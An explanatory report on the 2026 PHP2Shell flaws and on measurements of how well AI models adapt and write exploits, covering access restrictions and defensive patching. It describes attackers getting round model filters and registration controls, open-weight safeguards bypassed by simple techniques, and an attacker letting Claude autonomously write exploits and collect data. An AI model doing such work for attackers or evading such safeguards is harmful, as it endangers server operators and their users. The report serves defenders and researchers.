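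Attackers moved faster than administrators. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the hours before the announcement. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as saying that tens of thousands of attempts followed within 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions. The British government took down 32 of its online services, mostly as a precaution.

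Nearly a week later, about three quarters of the PHP services that reveal their version were still running a vulnerable one. That was 32.5 million services, according to figures from the scanning company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Some of them were probably safe, because Linux distributors often add a fix without changing the version number. Another 60 million services did not reveal their version.

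Very few of the attempts are known to have worked. CrowdStrike, a security company, wrote on 23 October that it had seen testing, probing and failed attacks, but no successful attacks on real systems or on its decoys. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported that attackers had used the bugs to break into a European government's systems, but then withdrew the claim because it could not confirm that they had got in that way.

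The first confirmed success came on the weekend of 24 October, when attackers ran code on one of the decoy servers set up by Adel Karimi of Perplexity. The server ran Apache with mod_php and PHP 8.4.26, the last version in that series before the fix. Teknófilo's *PHP2Shell ya se explota en ataques*, a Spanish news report, notes that the decoy used a single process. That makes an attack easier because the attacker's requests all reach the same memory, whereas a busy server would spread them across several processes.

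This shows that somebody other than the researchers had an exploit that could run code on Apache. Nobody has established whether that person wrote it with AI, wrote it by hand or adapted a published one.

Accounts of CISA's response give different dates because the agency acted twice. On 21 October it told organisations to install the fixes at once, but said it had not seen any exploitation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*. On Monday 26 October it added both bugs to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until the 29th to deal with them. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* and several other reports give the same date. Hacktron reported that the bugs were not on the list by 26 October, which fits if it checked before CISA updated the list that day. CISA lists a vulnerability only when it has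 evidence of exploitation, but it did not publish that evidence, so it is unclear whether it had any beyond Karimi's decoy.

Later attackers may have found easier targets than websites. An unverified summary by the aggregator OffSeq mentions attacks on network appliances that contain PHP, and fixes from Palo Alto Networks for its own devices. Appliances of the same model run identical software, so an exploit adapted to one can work on all of them.

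## Whether laboratory exploits become attacks, and who can make them

An exploit built in a laboratory is of little use to an attacker until it works on servers that differ from the test machine. In October 2026 Hacktron gave five AI models the same working PHP2Shell exploit and asked each to adapt it to a new server. Only the two closed models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, succeeded. The other three were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls.

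### Adapting an exploit to a new server

The original exploit worked over the web against an Apache server that ran PHP through mod_php. The new target also ran Apache with mod_php, but it hosted MediaWiki and sat behind a second web server, Caddy. Caddy received each request first and compressed the replies. Each model had its own isolated copy of the target and could reach it only through web requests. To succeed, a model had to run code on the target and retrieve a secret file.

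| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Code execution on the target | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Code execution on the target | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | Code execution locally, but not on the target | Over 20 h | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | No information leak | Over 20 h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | No information leak | Over 18 h | $120 |

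GLM 5.3 could evidently handle the memory corruption when it could watch the program run, but not when it saw only the server's responses. The other two open-weight models never obtained the leaked memory contents the exploit starts from. A small budget does not explain all the failures, because Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about as much to run as the models that succeeded.

This is strong evidence that the best models can adapt an exploit for a memory bug to another Apache server without much money or time. It is weaker evidence of a gap between closed and open-weight models, because Hacktron used a single target and reports one result per model. If luck alone had decided which two of the five models succeeded, the chance of it being the two closed ones would be one in ten. Hacktron also sells security services. But the result fits the firm's experience with other difficult targets, including Chrome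 and virtual machines, where open-weight models needed constant help and almost never produced a reliable exploit. Hacktron found DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about as good as the closed models on common flaws in web applications.

A public contest gave Hacktron a second, less controlled trial. The organiser offered a Bitcoin key to anyone who could run code on a server with a vulnerable version of PHP. For about the first ten hours, the server delivered only a static page, so the faulty PHP code never ran, but many people took the server's survival as proof that vendors had exaggerated the danger. After the organiser added a page that used PHP, Hacktron had Mythos adapt the firm's existing exploits, and in under two hours one worked on a nearly identical local copy of the server.

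That exploit never succeeded on the real server, because other contestants kept crashing PHP's workers, often within a minute of a restart. Another contestant did get code to run and won, although the key he recovered did not match the advertised address. The contest shows that the flaws were exploitable on an unusual setup, and that an exploit can fail on a live server because other people are attacking it at the same time.

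### How quickly a fix becomes an exploit

Hacktron's models began with a finished exploit. An n-day attacker often has only the developers' fix, and must work out from it what the bug was and how to exploit it. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this work Anthropic's models could do, using 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 to the core of Windows.

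For each Firefox bug, a model received the changed source code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and the engine versions before and after the fix. It did not receive the advisory or any input that triggered the bug, and it had no internet access. Xiao and colleagues first asked for an input that crashed only the older version. They then gave each model its own best crash and asked for an exploit that read a secret file. Every model had three attempts at each step.

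Mythos Preview crashed the engine with 14 of the 18 bugs and turned eight into working exploits. The first crash took about 12 minutes, the first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight exploits were ready within about 12 hours. These times are for the fastest of three attempts at each bug, so an attacker who tried only once might wait longer or fail. Opus 4.8, which is publicly available, caused 11 crashes but produced only two exploits, even with its safeguards off.

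The fixes for these bugs appeared in Mozilla's public source code a median of 19 days before users received them in a release. An attacker with Mythos Preview could therefore have had an exploit more than two weeks before users could update. Apache's source code is also public, and the delay between a fix and its release can be much longer. It was almost five months for the HTTP/2 double free.

Windows was a harder test because Microsoft does not publish its source code, so the models had to compare the compiled programs from before and after each fix. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of the 21 bugs within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. For another $15,700, or about $2,000 each, it turned eight of them into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Opus 4.8 caused 15 crashes and completed no exploits.

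Microsoft had rated exploitation as unlikely or less likely for 14 of these 21 bugs. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and fully exploited one that Microsoft had put in its lowest category. Administrators often use these ratings to decide which updates can wait. The ratings reflect what human researchers have found worth the effort, and Xiao and colleagues think the ratings may have to change.

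Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person without specialised expertise can now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. But by their own figures, the Firefox exploits took 12 hours and the Windows exploits cost over $15,000. Anthropic's specialists had also built the test machines and the tools that reported each crash. A novice would have to build these first, or have the model build them.

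Neither test involved a remote server. The Firefox exploits ran in the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's sandbox, and the Windows exploits started from an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker also has to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. They measured exploit writing, the step that used to need the scarcest skills. They cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 n-days.

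### What the attack records show

Lbath and colleagues found no evidence in public data that attacks now follow the disclosure of a bug sooner than they used to, as one would expect if attackers were already using AI in this way. They measured the time from a vulnerability's CVE record, the public entry that describes it under an official identifier, to its appearance in CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. They also measured how long exploit code took to appear in three public collections.

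| Measure | Earlier years | Most recent |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from CVE record to CISA listing | 2 to 5 days in each year from 2022 to 2025 | Still 2 to 5 days in 2026 |
| Share listed on or before the day of the record | 24% to 30% | No trend |
| Median time from CVE record to public exploit code | 1 to 2 days, 2020 to 2025 | 5 days in 2026 |
| Mandiant's mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018–19, 5 days in 2023 | About 7 days before the patch in 2025 |

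The last row seems to contradict the others. Mandiant's average fell below zero because many attacks began before a patch existed, and a few very early attacks can lower an average a lot without changing the median. Most of the fall came before 2024, when language models were not yet finding vulnerabilities in real software. Mandiant's figures therefore show that attackers became faster, but they are weak evidence that AI was the cause.

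Lbath and colleagues give two possible explanations for the flat trend, and say that the records cannot show which is correct. Defenders may have kept up with an increase in the number and severity of vulnerabilities. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, or may be using it in ways that the catalogues do not capture.

The catalogues are also poorly suited to detecting an early change. The 2026 figures cover only vulnerabilities published up to mid-July, before GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra were released and PHP2Shell was disclosed. The medians include only vulnerabilities that reached CISA's list within 90 days. If AI let attackers take a difficult bug they would otherwise have ignored and exploit it after 60 days, that bug would enter the data and could raise the median. A median also does not show how many bugs attackers use, and the number of new CVE records more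 than doubled in 2026.

CISA's date can be well after the first attack, because the agency waits for reliable evidence. In data based on CISA's dates, PHP2Shell counts as a bug that attackers took six days to exploit, although Amazon had recorded an attempt three days before the CVE record appeared.

So the records are good evidence against a large, general acceleration in attacks before the summer of 2026. They provide very little evidence about the autumn, or about rare attacks on well-defended servers.

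### What attackers have used AI for

The clearest case of criminals building a new exploit with AI involved a logic error, not memory corruption. According to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, a group planned to use a zero-day against many installations of a popular web-based administration tool. The exploit bypassed the second step of a login but needed a valid user name and password. Google's researchers inferred from the script's textbook style, tutorial-like comments and apparently invented severity score that a language model had helped write it. The tool's developer disclosed the flaw before the planned attacks.

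Attackers may have easier ways in than a memory bug. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes an attacker who gave Claude vague instructions and let it find exposed services, write exploit code and collect data. The attack used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were no longer the best models available. The commentary argues that everyday hacking no longer needs a frontier model, and that a model running on the attacker's own computer could do the same. Someone who can break in through a stolen password or a known flaw in a web application has little reason to spend days exploiting a heap overflow in Apache.

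In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that most of the criminal economy is not limited by any single task, so a better exploit writer alone would change little. He expects a larger effect from agents that run privately on open-weight models and help with every stage of an attack. His argument is consistent with Hacktron's view that making money from a break-in is a separate problem, but he thinks AI can help with that problem too.

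### Restricted models and filters

Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep their best exploit-writing models away from attackers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic reports in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had access to comparable models. Both companies require organisations to register before using the most capable models for this work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

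On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards a model needs. Under the framework's April 2025 version, a model reaches that level if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems, without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

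A model that meets the first condition could presumably exploit many memory bugs in servers like Apache. But the designation is OpenAI's own judgement and does not mean that Astra has exploited Apache. OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to Astra's full abilities, and the public version refuses advanced requests of this kind.

Such refusals depend partly on filters, separate systems that examine requests and block dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues had these filters switched off for their main ExploitGym trials, in which GPT-5.5 exploited 120 bugs. When they switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the agent produced no working exploits. The filters stopped it before it used any tools in 88.2% of cases. In the rest, it made an average of 4.4 requests to the model and did not get past initial exploration.

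This is a large effect, but Wang and colleagues used ordinary instructions and did not disguise their purpose. The result shows that the filters stop people who ask openly. A determined attacker might describe the task differently or divide it into harmless-looking parts. Filters can also obstruct administrators who want to know whether a bug in their own server is exploitable, so both companies run programmes that remove the filters for approved researchers.

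Registration has weaknesses too. Help Net Security reports that groups linked to China have automatically opened and cancelled large numbers of accounts for commercial models, and that one group ran a service that pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. This shows that attackers work to get round registration controls, although those accounts did not give access to the restricted models. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether identity checks reduce misuse and rated the evidence for them weak.

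### How far behind the open-weight models are

Restrictions on closed models matter less once an open-weight model can do the same work. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) announced GLM 5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so capable that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. Since the weights were released, anyone with enough hardware has been able to run the model.

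Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai trained GLM 5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Critics told them that such safeguards are hard to enforce once people can download and alter a model. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM 5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and governments distrust open-weight models. Regardless of the figures, someone who runs a model on their own computers can leave out the screening and monitoring.

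Anthropic also compared GLM 5.3 with Mythos Preview on the V8 bugs in ExploitBench. GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would often produce a gap of three or four percentage points between two equally good models, so the test does not show that either was better.

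These rates are much lower than the 18 of 41 bugs that Mythos Preview exploited in Lee and Brumley's original test, partly because they count every attempt instead of the best of three.

A smaller test had similar results. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM 5.3 gained full control of where the processor went next in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero. They also performed poorly in Hacktron's test, which used a later version of Kimi.

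GLM 5.3 matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, but in Hacktron's tests it failed where Mythos 5.1 succeeded. One reason is that Mythos 5.1 is about five months newer than Mythos Preview and scored much higher on a revised version of ExploitGym. An open-weight model that had caught up with Mythos Preview would still be behind Mythos 5.1.

The tasks also differ in how much feedback the attacker gets, which matters for Apache. A V8 exploit runs inside its target, whereas Hacktron's models had to attack through a proxy and could see only the replies. GLM 5.3's exploit worked locally but failed remotely, so the lack of feedback may have been the main obstacle. Chance may also have played a part. A model that fails in 88% of attempts on one benchmark can easily fail in a single attempt on something else, and Mythos Preview failed almost as often.

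Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up:

| Source | Estimated delay behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on GLM 5.3 | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, on twelve benchmarks | About 8 months |

The delay between frontier and open-weight models has probably been shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, puts it at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Calif was already using GPT-5.6 Sol at the end of July 2026. Counting from then, an open-weight model that can do what GPT-5.6 Sol did in Hacktron's test should appear between late November 2026 and the end of March 2027, if a delay of four to eight months also holds for remote exploits.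 The estimates of the delay come mostly from benchmarks, and open-weight models may be further behind on hard practical work, as Hacktron believes.

Open-weight models can already do some n-day work. Lbath and colleagues cite Epoch AI research in which GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out. Kumari reports that Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recent Chrome vulnerability and a second known flaw. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a person's attention. An attacker without access to the restricted models therefore cannot count on adapting an exploit to an unfamiliar server, but can use an open-weight model to do much of the preparation cheaply.

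### What shortens a server's exposure

Administrators can control how long their servers run vulnerable code, even though they cannot control who has which model. Lbath and colleagues found no study that tested a defence against attackers who use AI, so the evidence comes from ordinary attacks and measurements of how fast people install updates.

Fast patching matters more now than when an expert needed several weeks to write an exploit. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited vulnerabilities on their systems in 2025, according to a Verizon report that Lbath and colleagues cite. Automatic updates only partly solve this. In the studies that Lbath and colleagues reviewed, silent updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers and manual updates took 41, so attackers with an exploit on the first day would have weeks to use it.

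A web server can do much better than that average, because one administrator usually decides when it updates. Lbath and colleagues advise operators to apply updates by default and to measure how long each one takes to reach every machine. For Apache, that means installing the Linux distribution's security updates automatically, restarting the server, and checking that the old code is no longer running. The same applies to PHP and OpenSSL, whose bugs can also give an attacker control of an Apache worker. An automatic update occasionally breaks a site, so larger operators try it on a test server first, but the longer the test takes, the longer attackers have to exploit the unpatched server.

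Fast patching doesn't help until a fix is released. The fix for the HTTP/2 double free was public for five months before its release, and during that time administrators had no update to install and no advisory to read. Servers with HTTP/2 turned off were safe from the bug throughout. Removing unneeded modules therefore protects a site against unannounced bugs in them. Most of Apache's memory bugs in 2026 were in optional parts such as mod_ldap, mod_xml2enc and mod_vhost_alias, which many sites never use. HTTP/2 is harder to give up because it makes sites faster.

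Researchers have measured how much code this approach can remove, but not how many attacks it prevents. One study reviewed by Lbath and colleagues built the Linux kernel for a particular use, which cut the code an attacker could reach by 50% to 85%. More recently, a company used a language model to help remove a fifth of the code that a stranger could reach in OpenSSH, a remote-login program, before logging in.

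Isolation limits the damage if an attack succeeds. An administrator can run PHP in separate processes under its own account instead of inside Apache's workers, give each site its own account and database password, and block outgoing connections that the site does not need. Running PHP separately does not remove the PHP2Shell flaws, but an attacker who exploited them would control a PHP process instead of an Apache worker that may hold the site's encryption key. These barriers depend on the operating system, as Xint's attack on nginx showed, so administrators should update the kernel on the same schedule as Apache.

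Some systems cannot update quickly or at all, such as industrial controllers, medical devices and network appliances with a built-in web server. Xiao and colleagues expect cheaper exploits to harm these systems most. Government guidance is to keep them off the open internet. Someone who cannot reach a server cannot send it a malicious request, but nobody has measured how well this guidance works against real attacks.
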